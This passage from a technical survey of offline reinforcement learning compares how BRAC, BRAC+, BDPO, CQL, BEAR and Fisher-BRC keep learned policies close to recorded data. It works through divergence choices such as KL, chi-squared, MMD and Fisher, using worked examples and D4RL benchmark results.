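The experiments used four simulated robots: HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant. For each robot, Wu and colleagues trained a policy online with SAC until it reached a moderate return, then collected five datasets of one million transitions each. One dataset came from this partially trained policy without added noise. Each of the other four took 40 percent of its transitions from the policy, 40 percent from a noisy version of it and 20 percent from uniformly random actions. The noise was either a random action taken with probability 0.1 or 0.3, or Gaussian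 noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.3.

"Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning" tests six actor learning rates and five constraint strengths for each robot and each variant of the algorithm. With KL, α ranges from 0.1 to 10. The paper keeps the combination with the best average performance over the five datasets. It measures that performance in the simulator, which a real offline user could not do.

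These are average returns over the five datasets, as raw rewards instead of normalised scores:

| Robot | Partially trained policy | Behaviour cloning | KL in the actor only | KL in critic and actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,241 | 1,251 | 2,233 | 2,561 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,206 | 3,908 | 6,074 | 6,169 |
| Hopper | 1,202 | 559 | 2,040 | 2,389 |
| Walker2d | 1,439 | 1,205 | 2,860 | 3,096 |

Both versions did far better than the partially trained policy, and the value penalty roughly doubled its return on three of the four robots. A KL penalty thus allows large improvements when the data spread out around a reasonably good policy. Unconstrained SAC came close to these results on HalfCheetah, with an average return of 5,883, but failed on the other robots.

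The value penalty beats policy regularisation on 19 of the 20 datasets, though by less than 2 percent on average for HalfCheetah. Wu and colleagues call the advantage slight. They also saw it with the other divergences, which all performed about equally well after tuning. But the value penalty was somewhat more sensitive to the learning rate and constraint strength, so someone who doesn't tune these might not see the benefit.

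Wu and colleagues also compared a fixed α with an adaptive one. BEAR (Kumar et al., 2019) sets a limit on the divergence and raises α during training whenever the policy exceeds that limit. With the recommended limit, α kept rising, which means that the policy almost never satisfied the constraint and BEAR was in effect applying a large penalty instead of enforcing a limit. With both versions tuned, the fixed α performed slightly but consistently better.

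At test time, BRAC draws ten actions from the trained policy and executes the one with the highest Q-value, which makes the constraint weaker than α alone implies. In the rare-action example with α = 1, the policy takes the good action with probability 0.125, but ten draws include it with probability 0.74, compared with 0.40 for ten draws from the behaviour policy. The returns in the table therefore reflect both the penalty and this selection, and the trained policy on its own might do considerably worse.

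### BRAC+ and a bound on the divergence

BRAC did much worse on some of D4RL's mixed datasets. On Hopper medium-expert, its two versions scored 1.9 and 0.8, while behaviour cloning scored 111.9. A policy held close to an accurate clone would also have scored well, so the cause must be the density estimate, the critic or the optimisation, rather than too strong a constraint.

Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna (2021), in *BRAC+*, changed the first two of these. They model the behaviour policy with a conditional variational autoencoder, which can represent several clusters. Its decoder turns a hidden variable z into a distribution over actions, p(a|s,z), and its encoder q(z|s,a) estimates which z produced a given action. The exact probability of an action requires an integral over all z, but a standard lower bound exists:

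log π_β(a|s) ≥ E[log p(a|s,z)] − KL(q(z|s,a)‖p(z)), with z drawn from q(z|s,a).

Here p(z) is a standard Gaussian. Replacing log π_β with something smaller makes the reverse KL larger, so the result is an upper bound. Zhang and colleagues compute it as the average of

KL(π(·|s)‖p(·|s,z)) + KL(q(z|s,a)‖p(z)).

Both terms compare Gaussians, so each has an exact formula like the one above. Using these formulas gives less random error than estimating the divergence from sampled log-probabilities.

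Zhang and colleagues argue that the gap between the bound and the true divergence is a constant that they can absorb into the limit they set. This is only approximately right, because the gap depends on how well the encoder handles the learned policy's actions, which change during training. The bound can only overstate the divergence, so the error is on the cautious side.

BRAC+ also proves that the critic's values can keep rising even when the policy stays close to the data, if the network generalises badly between actions. The method therefore penalises the slope of Q with respect to the action, with a weight that increases with the policy's divergence from the data. Without this term, Q-values diverged on three of the six datasets in the ablation. The term can also suppress correct generalisation, and it lowered performance on Hopper medium-replay when used with a different divergence.

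On the six medium-expert and medium-replay datasets, BRAC+ averaged 76.3, against 28.1 for BRAC with policy regularisation and 28.9 for BRAC with the value penalty. Summed over the six datasets, BRAC+ leads the policy-regularised version by 289 points, of which 109 come from Hopper medium-expert. Zhang and colleagues credit the gain to the bound, but their ablations vary only the divergence and the slope penalty. They do not compare the bound with a sampled KL, so it is unclear how much the bound contributes.

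On random data, BRAC+ performed about as well as unconstrained SAC, scoring 29.7 on HalfCheetah, 12.2 on Hopper and 2.3 on Walker2d. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random datasets contain several disconnected clusters of actions, and that a policy under a KL penalty can get stuck in one of them.

### A reverse-KL penalty for diffusion policies

BRAC and BRAC+ both train a Gaussian actor, which has one peak even if the optimal policy, π_β·exp(Q/α), has several. A diffusion model can represent many peaks. It starts from random noise and removes the noise in N steps. At each step, a neural network predicts the mean of a Gaussian, and the model samples from that Gaussian. But the KL penalty requires the action's log-probability, which is hard to compute because many noise paths can end in the same action.

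Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by comparing the whole path instead of the final action. They first train a reference diffusion model on the data. The policy, a second diffusion model, starts from the same distribution of noise. With aⁿ for the partly denoised action at step n, the divergence between the two paths is the average over the policy's paths of

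Σₙ ‖μₙ^π(aⁿ) − μₙ^β(aⁿ)‖² / (2σₙ²).

Each term is the squared distance between the means that the two models predict, divided by twice the variance of that step.

Gao and colleagues prove that this pathwise penalty has the same optimal policy as the ordinary reverse KL. The path divergence is the sum of the divergence between the final actions and the divergence between the paths that lead to a given final action. The optimal policy makes the second part zero, which leaves the ordinary KL. A more accurate model of the data therefore does not change the trade-off between closeness and value, and the rare good action still gets a probability of only 0.125 at α = 1.

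The BDPO algorithm subtracts the path penalty from both the critic's target and the actor's objective, as in BRAC's value penalty. It also trains a second value function for partly denoised actions, so the actor can learn one denoising step at a time without differentiating through the whole path.

Gao and colleagues checked BDPO against the formula on two-dimensional datasets in which every point has a known value. Resampling the points with weights exp(Q/α) gives the correct distribution directly. At α = 0.06, BDPO's samples closely matched that distribution, including on a dataset with eight separate clusters.

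On nine D4RL locomotion datasets, BDPO scored a total of 852.1, compared with 698.5 for CQL and 836.4 for DAC, another diffusion method. Its medium-replay scores were 53.9 on HalfCheetah, 102.2 on Hopper and 99.0 on Walker2d, so a method with a reverse-KL penalty can perform well on mixed data. Gao and colleagues tuned the constraint strength for each robot and then held it fixed, because adapting it made the penalty fluctuate.

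They also replaced BDPO's diffusion policy with a Gaussian or deterministic one on two datasets, retuning the penalty strength each time. The simpler policies generally learned faster but often ended with lower scores. Each was paired with a behaviour model of the same simpler type, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of a flexible actor from the benefit of a better density estimate. BDPO also averages over ten critics and lowers its targets where they disagree, which guards against overestimation independently of the KL penalty. Like BRAC, it draws ten actions at test time and executes the one with the highest Q-value.

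## How does CQL hold the policy near the data by changing the value function?

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced conservative Q-learning (CQL), which changes the critic's loss so that actions lose value if the policy takes them more often than they appear in the data. The actor then moves back toward the data by maximising Q. BRAC and its successors instead subtract a divergence from the policy's objective, and most of them need a fitted model of π_β to compute it. CQL needs no such model and adds no closeness term to the actor's objective.

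Averaged over the states in the dataset, the critic minimises

α(E_π[Q(s,a)] − E_β[Q(s,a)]) + ½E_β[(Q(s,a) − y)²],

where E_π is an average over the learned policy's actions and E_β an average over the recorded ones.

The E_π term lowers Q on the actions that the policy is likely to choose. If the actor has shifted toward the ten-unit dose that no doctor tried, this term lowers the critic's estimate for that dose, which the data can't correct because they contain no record of it. The −E_β term raises Q on the recorded actions, so the two terms act in opposite directions on an action common to the policy and the data. The squared error fits Q to the usual Bellman target y, which ties the values to the rewards. A larger α strengthens the constraint.

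### How far each value moves

The effect is easiest to calculate in the tabular case, where the critic stores a separate number for every state and action. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to one of these numbers to zero gives

α[π(a|s) − π_β(a|s)] + π_β(a|s)[Q(s,a) − y] = 0,

and therefore

Q(s,a) = y − α[π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1].

CQL pushes an action's value below the Bellman target if the policy takes the action more often than it appears in the data, and above the target if the policy takes it less often. When the two probabilities match, the value stays at the target.

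In the rare-action example, suppose the policy has come to take each action half the time, and α = 0.1. The good action is ten times as likely under the policy as in the data, so its value falls by 0.9, from 1 to 0.1. The bad action's value rises from 0 to 0.05. The two values are now almost equal, although the data clearly show which action is better. The loss treats a value supported by fifty records the same as one inflated by extrapolation.

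The formula does not depend on the size of the dataset either, so a good action that makes up 5 percent of the records has its value lowered by the same amount whether there are a thousand records or a million. Kumar and colleagues describe a variant that divides π − π_β by the number of times the action occurs, so that the shift shrinks toward zero as data accumulate, but their main algorithm uses the ratio.

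If the policy takes an action that never occurs in the data, the ratio is infinite. The loss then keeps pushing the action's value down because no squared error counteracts the push. The analysis avoids this case by assuming that every action has nonzero probability under the behaviour policy.

### The penalty implied by the shift

The actor cares about the average value of its own actions. Averaging the shift over them gives −α times

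E_π[π(a|s)/π_β(a|s) − 1] = Σₐ [π(a|s) − π_β(a|s)]² / π_β(a|s).

The equality follows from expanding the square, since both sets of probabilities sum to 1. The right-hand side is the Pearson χ² divergence, which is zero only when the two policies are identical.

Kumar and colleagues prove that this makes CQL equivalent to a penalised search for a policy. Suppose that each candidate policy has its own critic, trained to convergence with the CQL loss. The policy whose critic gives it the highest value at the starting states is then the one that maximises

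J(π) − [α/(1−γ)]·E[χ²(π, π_β)].

Here J(π) is the policy's return in a model of the environment built from the recorded transitions, and the second average is over the states that the policy visits in that model. The proof treats the shift as a change in the reward, from r to r − α(π/π_β − 1). The policy is therefore penalized for diverging from π_β in later states as well as the current one, as with BRAC's value penalty. The result holds in the tabular case and requires refitting the critic for every candidate policy.

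In the rare-action example there is only one decision, so the objective is E_π[Q] − α·E_π[π/π_β − 1]. If p is the good action's share of the data and q its probability under the policy, this equals

q − α(q − p)² / [p(1−p)],

which is highest at

q = p + p(1−p)/(2α),

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. With p = 0.05, the good action gets a probability of 0.074 at α = 1 and 0.29 at α = 0.1. It gets full probability only when α is 0.025 or less. Under reverse KL, α = 0.1 was already enough for a probability of 0.999.

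The difference comes from what each divergence charges for a large ratio. Always taking the good action makes π/π_β equal to 1/p. The χ² penalty charges for the ratio itself, at 1/p − 1, while reverse KL charges only for its logarithm:

| Good action's share of the data | χ² cost of always taking it | Reverse-KL cost | Largest α at which χ² allows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 3.0 | 0.025 |
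| 0.005 | 199 | 5.3 | 0.0025 |
| 0.0005 | 1,999 | 7.6 | 0.00025 |

A hundredfold drop in frequency therefore requires a hundredfold reduction in α, compared with a 2.6-fold reduction under reverse KL. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2021) identifies CQL's penalty as Pearson χ² and reports that CQL's scores fell as random data replaced expert data. We would expect this decline from a penalty so sensitive to frequency, but a smaller share of expert data also gives the critic less to learn from.

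These figures overstate the constraint somewhat, because CQL does not refit its critic for every candidate policy. It alternates between short updates of the critic and the actor, holding the current Q fixed while it updates the actor. In the example, this training can settle on a mixture of the two actions only when their shifted values are equal. This happens at q = p + p(1−p)/α, twice as far from the behaviour policy as the optimum above. The good action's probability is then 0.098 at α = 1 and 0.525 at α = 0.1, and it reaches 1 once α is 0.05 or less. The required α is still proportional to the good action's share of the data.

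### What the lower bound guarantees

Kumar and colleagues designed the loss to prevent overestimation, and their central theorem concerns the policy's estimated value. In the tabular case, with no sampling error, the estimate V̂(s) satisfies

V̂(s) = V(s) − α·(expected discounted sum of χ² over the states visited from s).

Since χ² is never negative, V̂ never exceeds the true value V. A policy's true return is therefore at least what its critic predicts. Unconstrained training fails because the actor improves its predicted return by exploiting inflated estimates, and this bound prevents that.

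The guarantee covers only the average over the policy's actions, so individual values can be too high, as the bad action's was above. Omitting the upward push on recorded actions would give a lower bound for every action, but would reduce the policy's estimated value by a further α/(1−γ), or 100α when γ = 0.99. Kumar and colleagues prove that if the upward push uses any distribution other than the behaviour policy, the bound on the average fails for some policies.

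With a finite dataset, chance can make the recorded rewards and transitions look better than the true ones. The bound then holds with high probability if α is large enough for the penalty to outweigh this error, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records in a state. The required α is inversely proportional to χ², so it grows without limit as the policy approaches the behaviour policy. In a state where the two policies match exactly, the penalty is zero and cannot offset an overestimate caused by chance.

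A lower bound is also little evidence that the chosen policy is good. The guarantee holds in the example at α = 0.1, where the optimal policy under the penalty has an estimated value of 0.17 and a true value of 0.29. Always taking the good action would earn 1, but its estimated value is 1 − 0.1 × 19 = −0.9, which is lower than the behaviour policy's 0.05.

### The version that people use

The practical algorithm changes the downward push. Instead of sampling from the current actor, Kumar and colleagues push down on the distribution that maximises the average Q-value plus its own entropy, a measure of randomness. This is the softmax of the critic's values:

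π_Q(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ_b exp Q(s,b).

Substituting it into the loss gives

α·E_β[log Σ_b exp Q(s,b) − Q(s,a)] + ½E_β[(Q(s,a) − y)²].

The log-sum-exp term is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimizing it mostly lowers the highest action values. The derivation of the shift still applies, with π_Q in place of π.

Kostrikov and colleagues point out that the expression in the first pair of brackets equals −log π_Q(a|s), the behaviour-cloning loss for the softmax policy. The critic's loss therefore contains a forward KL divergence, and the resulting reduction in the softmax policy's value is a χ² divergence.

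In the rare-action example, this version can reverse the critic's ranking. At α = 1, the critic's value is −1.44 for the good action and 0.13 for the bad one. An algorithm that always takes the highest-valued action, as Kumar and colleagues' version for Atari games does, would choose the bad action every time. The ranking is correct only when α is below about 0.106, and then the same algorithm always chooses the good action. With an actor that follows π_Q, the probability of the good action changes gradually with α and is 0.17 at α = 1.

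With continuous actions, the sum becomes an integral that has no exact formula. Kumar and colleagues estimate it from ten uniformly random actions and ten from the current policy, weighting each by the inverse of its sampling probability. These weights become erratic when actions have many dimensions. For a simulated hand with 24 joints, a variant that replaces the uniform prior with the previous policy avoids the weights and trains more stably. On human demonstrations of manipulating a pen, the variant scored 55.8 and the standard version 37.5. In a separate comparison, the variant did worse than the standard version on all three locomotion datasets.

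The strength α can be fixed or adjusted during training. To adjust it, the user sets a budget τ for the bracketed gap, and α rises while the gap exceeds τ and falls toward zero otherwise. Adjusting α raised the success rate in one medium-sized AntMaze task from 21 to 53 percent. The Q-values are sensitive to τ. With τ = 2, α sometimes climbed into the millions and the Q-values fell to around −1,000,000. With τ = 10 on human demonstrations, the penalty was sometimes too weak and the Q-values diverged upward. Kumar and colleagues chose τ by looking at the predicted Q-values, which does not require running the policy.

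### Is CQL a density constraint?

CQL's inventors describe it as pessimism about values and write that CQL methods "do not use a policy constraint". The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats it as conservative value estimation. But in *Offline RL with Realistic Datasets*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), two of whom helped invent CQL, write that it enforces a distributional constraint "implicitly", and they base a variant, CQL (ReDS), on that interpretation.

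The two descriptions are compatible in the tabular case, because the pessimism is exactly proportional to a divergence between action probabilities. Which divergence appears depends on the details of the critic's loss, however. Eysenbach, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *A Connection between One-Step RL and Critic Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a close relative of CQL that trains the critic with a cross-entropy loss instead of squared error and applies the penalty to log(Q + 1). With a penalty weight of 1, the critic converges to the behaviour policy's own Q-values multiplied by π_β/π. An actor that maximises the logarithm of this product is maximising

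E_π[log Q^β(s,a)] − KL(π‖π_β),

where Q^β is the value of an action if the behaviour policy takes over afterwards. The penalty is now a reverse KL instead of χ², and the policy improves on the behaviour policy only once instead of repeatedly. This proof is also tabular, and it assumes positive rewards and exact targets. Eysenbach and colleagues report that it nevertheless made accurate predictions about ordinary CQL with commonly used settings, although they caution that practical versions of the two methods do not always behave alike.

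The tabular argument fails for a neural network because changing the value of one action also changes the values of similar actions and states. CQL's push on the value of a rare good action may therefore spread to its neighbours or have less effect than it would in a table. Kumar and colleagues extend the lower bound to critics that are linear in fixed features, and to networks that behave almost linearly during small training steps, provided α is large enough to cover the approximation error. They leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work.

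Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, give the first analysis of how much data CQL needs beyond the tabular case. They assume that the set of functions available to the critic contains the true optimal Q, and that a second set contains the Bellman target of every function in the first. Under these assumptions and some conditions on the data, the gap to the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records. But the analysis adds an explicit penalty on the policy's divergence from a reference policy, and the bound grows without limit as the penalty's weight goes to zero. The theorem therefore cannot establish that CQL's own loss constrains the policy enough. Liu and colleagues also prove that efficient learning requires some condition beyond the two assumptions about the critic,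 even if the data cover the best policy well.

Measurements on real networks are more direct evidence of CQL's pessimism than the χ² formula. On three Hopper datasets, Kumar and colleagues compared the critic's predicted value with the discounted return the policy earned. CQL's predictions were too low by 43, 11 and 7. Without the upward push on recorded actions, they were too low by 151, 23 and 157, and the theory also predicts lower values without that push. BEAR, which constrains the policy but not the critic, overestimated the return on all three datasets, by between 4 and 1,399.

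They also compared the value of recorded actions with the highest value among randomly sampled ones. The recorded actions generally had higher values under CQL but lower values under BEAR, where the gap grew during training on expert data until the policy's performance collapsed. Lowering the critic's values thus removes a source of error that a constraint on the actor does not. None of these tests checks whether an action's value falls in proportion to π/π_β.

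CQL's performance also depends on choices that the theory does not cover. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023) raised CQL's total score on nine D4RL locomotion datasets from 698.5 to 731.9 by sampling 50 actions instead of 10 from each proposal distribution, lowering the actor's learning rate and changing the activation function. Removing the tanh function that keeps the actor's actions within their limits reduced the total by 17 percent.

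## Does the choice of divergence matter?

At the same α, reverse KL lets the policy take the rare good action far more often than χ² does. Researchers disagree about whether such differences affect results on robots. In 2019, Kumar and colleagues argued that maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which their BEAR algorithm uses, suits poor data better than KL does. Later that year, Wu and colleagues compared MMD, KL and Wasserstein distance within BRAC and found that none was consistently better than the others.

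### Seven measures of closeness

Each definition below applies to a single state.

| Divergence | Definition | What training must estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | Average of log(π_β/π) over the data's actions | Only the policy's own density at recorded actions |
| Reverse KL | Average of log(π/π_β) over the policy's actions | The behaviour policy's density, or the ratio π/π_β |
| χ² | Average of π/π_β − 1 over the policy's actions | The same ratio, although CQL avoids this by changing the critic's loss |
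| Total variation | Half the sum of \|π − π_β\| over all actions | Both densities |
| 1-Wasserstein | Smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one policy into the other | A test function, learned from samples of both policies |
| MMD | Difference in average similarity within and between the two sets of actions | Several sampled actions from both policies in the same state |
| Fisher | Average squared gap between the slopes of log π and log π_β, over the policy's actions | The slopes of both log-densities |

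KL, χ² and total variation compare only probabilities. If doctors never gave more than 3 units of a drug, these measures treat doses of 3.1 and 10 units alike. Wasserstein distance and MMD also depend on how far apart the actions are. MMD measures similarity with a kernel k, which equals 1 for identical actions and falls toward 0 as they move apart:

MMD² = E[k(x,x′)] + E[k(y,y′)] − 2E[k(x,y)].

Here x and x′ are independent actions from the learned policy, and y and y′ are independent actions from the behaviour policy.

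To estimate Wasserstein distance, Wu and colleagues train a network g to make its average output differ as much as possible between the two sets of actions, with its slope limited to at most 1. They simultaneously train the actor to shrink that difference. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Regularization via Optimal Transport Maps* (2025) reports that such adversarial training was unstable and failed on many tasks. Fisher divergence is easier to compute for some models because it compares the slopes of log densities, which don't depend on the constant that makes probabilities sum to 1. It therefore works with unnormalised densities, as *Interpretation and Generalization of Score Matching* (2012) explains.

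### The price of a rare good action

In the rare-action example, p is again the good action's share of the data and q its probability under the policy, which maximises q − αD for a divergence D. For forward KL,

D = p·ln(p/q) + (1−p)·ln((1−p)/(1−q)),

and setting the derivative to zero gives q(1−q) = α(q−p). The table compares the solutions for p = 0.05. Its last column repeats the calculation for a good action that appears in only one record in 2,000.

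| Divergence | Cost of always taking the good action | q at α = 1 | q at α = 0.2 | q at α = 0.1 | q at α = 0.2 if p = 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.224 | 0.812 | 0.906 | 0.800 |
| Reverse KL | ln(1/p) = 3.0 | 0.125 | 0.887 | 0.999 | 0.069 |
| χ² | 1/p − 1 = 19 | 0.074 | 0.169 | 0.288 | 0.002 |
| Total variation | 1 − p = 0.95 | any from 0.05 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the actions lie one unit apart, the 1-Wasserstein distance gives the same results as total variation. MMD² is proportional to (q−p)², so it also stays bounded as the good action gets rarer. Fisher divergence needs continuous actions.

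Forward KL allows more probability on the good action than reverse KL does when the penalty is strong. But under forward KL the bad action's probability never reaches zero, because each halving of it adds about 0.66 to the divergence. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for rewards with two outcomes, the best policy under forward KL always keeps some probability on the worse one.

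Under reverse KL, the whole penalty of 3.0 comes from the good action. Under χ², dropping the bad action accounts for 0.95 of the total penalty of 19, and raising the good action's probability accounts for the other 18.05. The rationale for this steep penalty is that an action with few records has a less reliable value estimate. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes χ² to prevent overoptimisation when language models learn from fixed data, and proves a lower bound against KL regularisation in offline reinforcement learning.

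The last column shows forward KL's advantage with very rare actions, but the same property makes it risky. If an action never occurs in the data and the critic overestimates its value at 1, forward KL at α = 0.2 still gives it a probability of 0.8. Reverse KL and χ² would give it zero probability. TD3+BC avoids this failure because its squared distance grows as the policy moves away from the recorded actions.

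These differences matter less when the constraint is tight. *TMPO* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to show that a forward KL of at most δ limits the change in any outcome's probability to √(δ/2). The same bound holds for reverse KL. With δ = 0.02, the good action's probability cannot rise above 0.15 under either divergence.

### Covering both clusters or choosing one

Researchers often call forward KL "mode-covering" and reverse KL "mode-seeking", where a mode is a peak of the distribution. Take the drivers who pass an obstacle at −0.5 or +0.5, half on each side, and give each cluster a standard deviation of 0.1. A policy with a single Gaussian can either spread across both clusters or settle on one:

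| Gaussian policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 0.51 | 0.94 | 3.7 |
| Mean +0.5, standard deviation 0.1 | 24.3 | 0.69 |

Forward KL strongly favours the wide Gaussian, whose most likely action hits the obstacle. Reverse KL favours the narrow one, which leaves out half of the drivers for a penalty of only ln 2. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) illustrates the same contrast with a single-peaked student model that learns from a two-peaked teacher.

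This intuition describes how a limited policy fits the data when rewards play no part. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash et al., 2025) shows mathematically and in experiments that it does not necessarily hold for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, where coverage depends mainly on the penalty's strength and on the scale of rewards relative to the reference probabilities.

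In the obstacle example, too, whether a policy covers both routes depends on more than the direction of the KL. If the routes have equal value, a flexible policy under reverse KL keeps the 50–50 split at any α, because the equal values scale both probabilities by the same factor. If one route is worth 1 and the other 0.9, then at α = 0.02 reverse KL gives the better route a probability of 0.993, and forward KL also favors it heavily, with a probability of 0.91.

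### BEAR's case for MMD

Kumar and colleagues wanted a support constraint, which would let a policy choose any action that the behaviour policy takes with more than a threshold probability. An error bound led them to prefer this rule, but they could not enforce it directly and used MMD as an approximation. BEAR trains as follows:

1. For each next state, it draws several actions from the actor. It scores each action with a weighted mix of the lowest and highest estimates from several critics, and uses the highest score in the Bellman target.
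2. In the current state, it draws a few actions from the actor and a few from a Gaussian clone of the data, then computes the MMD between the two samples.
3. It updates the actor to maximise the lowest critic estimate while keeping the average MMD at or below 0.05 by adapting the multiplier α.

When the trained policy runs, BEAR picks the best of several sampled actions, as BRAC does.

An exact MMD would match the two distributions, including their densities. Kumar and colleagues' argument depends on estimating the MMD from few samples, which give little information about a distribution's shape. In simulations with up to about ten samples, they compared a one-dimensional Gaussian with itself and with a uniform distribution over roughly the same range. The uniform distribution sometimes had a lower MMD to the Gaussian than the Gaussian had to itself, and widening the uniform distribution's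 range raised its MMD. A policy under such a constraint could therefore change its probabilities within the data's range but would be penalized for leaving it.

This is a mild test, because the two distributions have the same centre. In the rare-action example, four draws from the behaviour policy contain no good action 81 percent of the time. The estimate is then the same as if the good action were absent from the data. More samples would include the good action, but would also show that it is rare. With actions one unit apart and a kernel width of 10, one of the values Kumar and colleagues used, keeping the exact MMD within 0.05 limits the good action's probability to 0.16.

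BEAR could still take the good action often. With a probability of 0.16 per draw, the action appears at least once in ten draws 83 percent of the time, and BEAR would then select it if the critic were accurate. Mao and colleagues class BEAR as a support constraint, but in this state the policy behaves like one more because of the critic's selection than because of the MMD limit.

Kumar and colleagues' experiments favoured MMD over KL. On data from partially trained policies, KL worked well for HalfCheetah, but Q-values tended to diverge for Hopper and Walker2d, where KL remained worse after extensive tuning of its multiplier. MMD did slightly better with four samples than with ten, which they took as support for their argument.

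### BRAC's comparison

Wu and colleagues tested MMD, Wasserstein distance and two estimates of reverse KL, one from a cloned policy and one from the dual form. They searched a separate range of constraint strengths for each measure: 3 to 300 for MMD, 0.1 to 10 for KL and 0.3 to 30 for Wasserstein. These are the average returns over five datasets per robot, with the penalty in both the critic and the actor:

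| Robot | MMD | KL from a clone | KL in dual form | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,684 | 2,561 | 2,411 | 2,487 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,300 | 6,169 | 6,193 | 5,987 |
| Hopper | 2,036 | 2,389 | 1,908 | 1,957 |
| Walker2d | 3,090 | 3,096 | 3,147 | 2,795 |

MMD performed best on two robots, and each form of KL performed best on one. The largest gap was 25 percent, on Hopper. Other design choices had effects of similar size. A simplified BEAR, which kept MMD in the actor but used a fixed α and the minimum of two critics, had returns 13 to 29 percent higher than the original BEAR.

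Wu and colleagues warn that anyone who tunes hyperparameters for MMD and reuses them for KL will wrongly conclude that KL is worse. This might explain part of the disagreement, but Kumar and colleagues did tune the KL multiplier, so it can't explain all of it unless their search missed another hyperparameter, such as the actor's learning rate, which Wu and colleagues tuned along with the multiplier.

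Wu and colleagues also briefly tried relaxed versions of KL and Wasserstein distance designed to match supports, and saw no clear benefit. They conjecture that noise in the behaviour policy mostly increases the variety of states in the data, with little variety of actions within any one state. A continuous-control robot rarely returns to exactly the same state, so a dataset may seldom contain both a common bad action and a rare good one for the same state. However, networks generalise between similar states, and Wu and colleagues did not measure the variety of actions.

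They limited their conclusion, expecting the difference between matching supports and matching densities to matter more in small state spaces or in contextual bandits, where each episode has a single decision. In preliminary work on smaller datasets, they struggled to find settings that worked consistently across random seeds. Each robot's data came from only one trained policy, so the experiment did not test mixtures of policies with different levels of skill.

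*General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets with Low Stochasticity* (Wang, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) tests mixed datasets for Hopper and Walker2d, which combine data from four policies of different skill, without action noise. Its penalty compares how often the policy and the data visit each state-action pair, and can use one function when the ratio of these frequencies is large and another when it is small. In an algorithm called Flex-f-Q, using KL for both gave the best Hopper score, 80.8, compared with 49.2 for the worst combination, but it made training diverge on Walker2d. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single function is likely to work best everywhere.

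Wang and colleagues report larger gaps between divergences than those in BRAC, which suggests that the choice matters more on mixed data. However, they used a heuristic to set the penalty weights during training and don't describe a separate search for each divergence. Some of the gaps could therefore reflect poor settings, as Wu and colleagues warned.

### Fisher-BRC's critic

Fisher-BRC uses the divergence to determine the critic's values away from the data. Kostrikov and colleagues first fit a behaviour model μ, a mixture of five Gaussians, and then define the critic as

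Q(s,a) = O(s,a) + log μ(a|s),

where O is a neural network that they call the offset. The critic minimises the usual squared Bellman error plus

λ·E[‖∇ₐO(s,a)‖²], with a drawn from π(·|s).

A larger λ means a stronger constraint, and the default is 0.1. On recorded actions, the Bellman error trains the offset to supply whatever correction makes Q match its target. The data provide no such correction for an action like the ten-unit dose. The penalty keeps the offset nearly flat there, so Q falls as log μ falls.

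The penalty is related to Fisher divergence through the critic's softmax policy, which also appears in CQL. The gradient of this policy's log-probability with respect to the action is ∇ₐQ, which differs from the gradient of log μ by ∇ₐO. The penalty is therefore the Fisher divergence between the softmax policy and the behaviour model, except that Kostrikov and colleagues sample actions from the trained actor instead of the softmax policy. They add an entropy bonus to the actor's objective so that the actor approximates the softmax policy. In early experiments, reversing the direction of the divergence made little difference.

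Fisher divergence is barely sensitive to the proportions of well-separated clusters, which *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* (2022) calls a "blindness problem". Suppose the data have clusters at −0.5 and +0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Changing the split from 95–5 to 5–95 produces a divergence of less than 0.01, while moving both clusters by 0.1 produces a divergence of 100. This is a defect in density estimation, but in offline reinforcement learning it lets a policy move most of its probability to a rare good cluster with almost no penalty. An actor that follows the critic's slope may still fail to reach that cluster, because log μ is very low between the two.

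Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate Fisher-BRC with a single decision. The data contain 1,000 actions spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25, and the best actions are at the two ends. Depending on α, BRAC's objective peaked either near 0 or far outside the data. Fisher-BRC's objective peaked at the best actions for every λ they show. However, they modelled the behaviour with a Laplace distribution, which peaks at 0 even though the data do not. This poor fit caused BRAC's pull toward 0, since an accurate density would be flat across the recorded range.

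On D4RL's fifteen locomotion datasets, Kostrikov and colleagues report scores that sum to 1,020.8 for Fisher-BRC, 865.7 for their own version of CQL and 296.9 for BRAC with the value penalty. Hopper medium accounts for 69 points of Fisher-BRC's 155-point lead over CQL. On the three medium-replay datasets, Fisher-BRC totals 120.6 and CQL 87.5. Fisher-BRC took 7.6 hours to train, including the behaviour model, compared with 16.3 for CQL.

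Fisher-BRC's large lead over BRAC can't be attributed to the Fisher divergence alone, because Fisher-BRC also has a more flexible behaviour model, a different critic, and a bonus of 5 added to every reward. The bonus favours staying upright in tasks that end when the robot falls. Kostrikov and colleagues added it to match a similar effect in CQL.

Kostrikov and colleagues also varied λ, the weight on the penalty. Without the penalty, performance collapsed on most of the tasks they tested. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 improved results on expert data but lowered them on the medium datasets. They attribute the drop to staying too close to a highly suboptimal behaviour policy.

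## How much improvement does a density constraint allow in theory?

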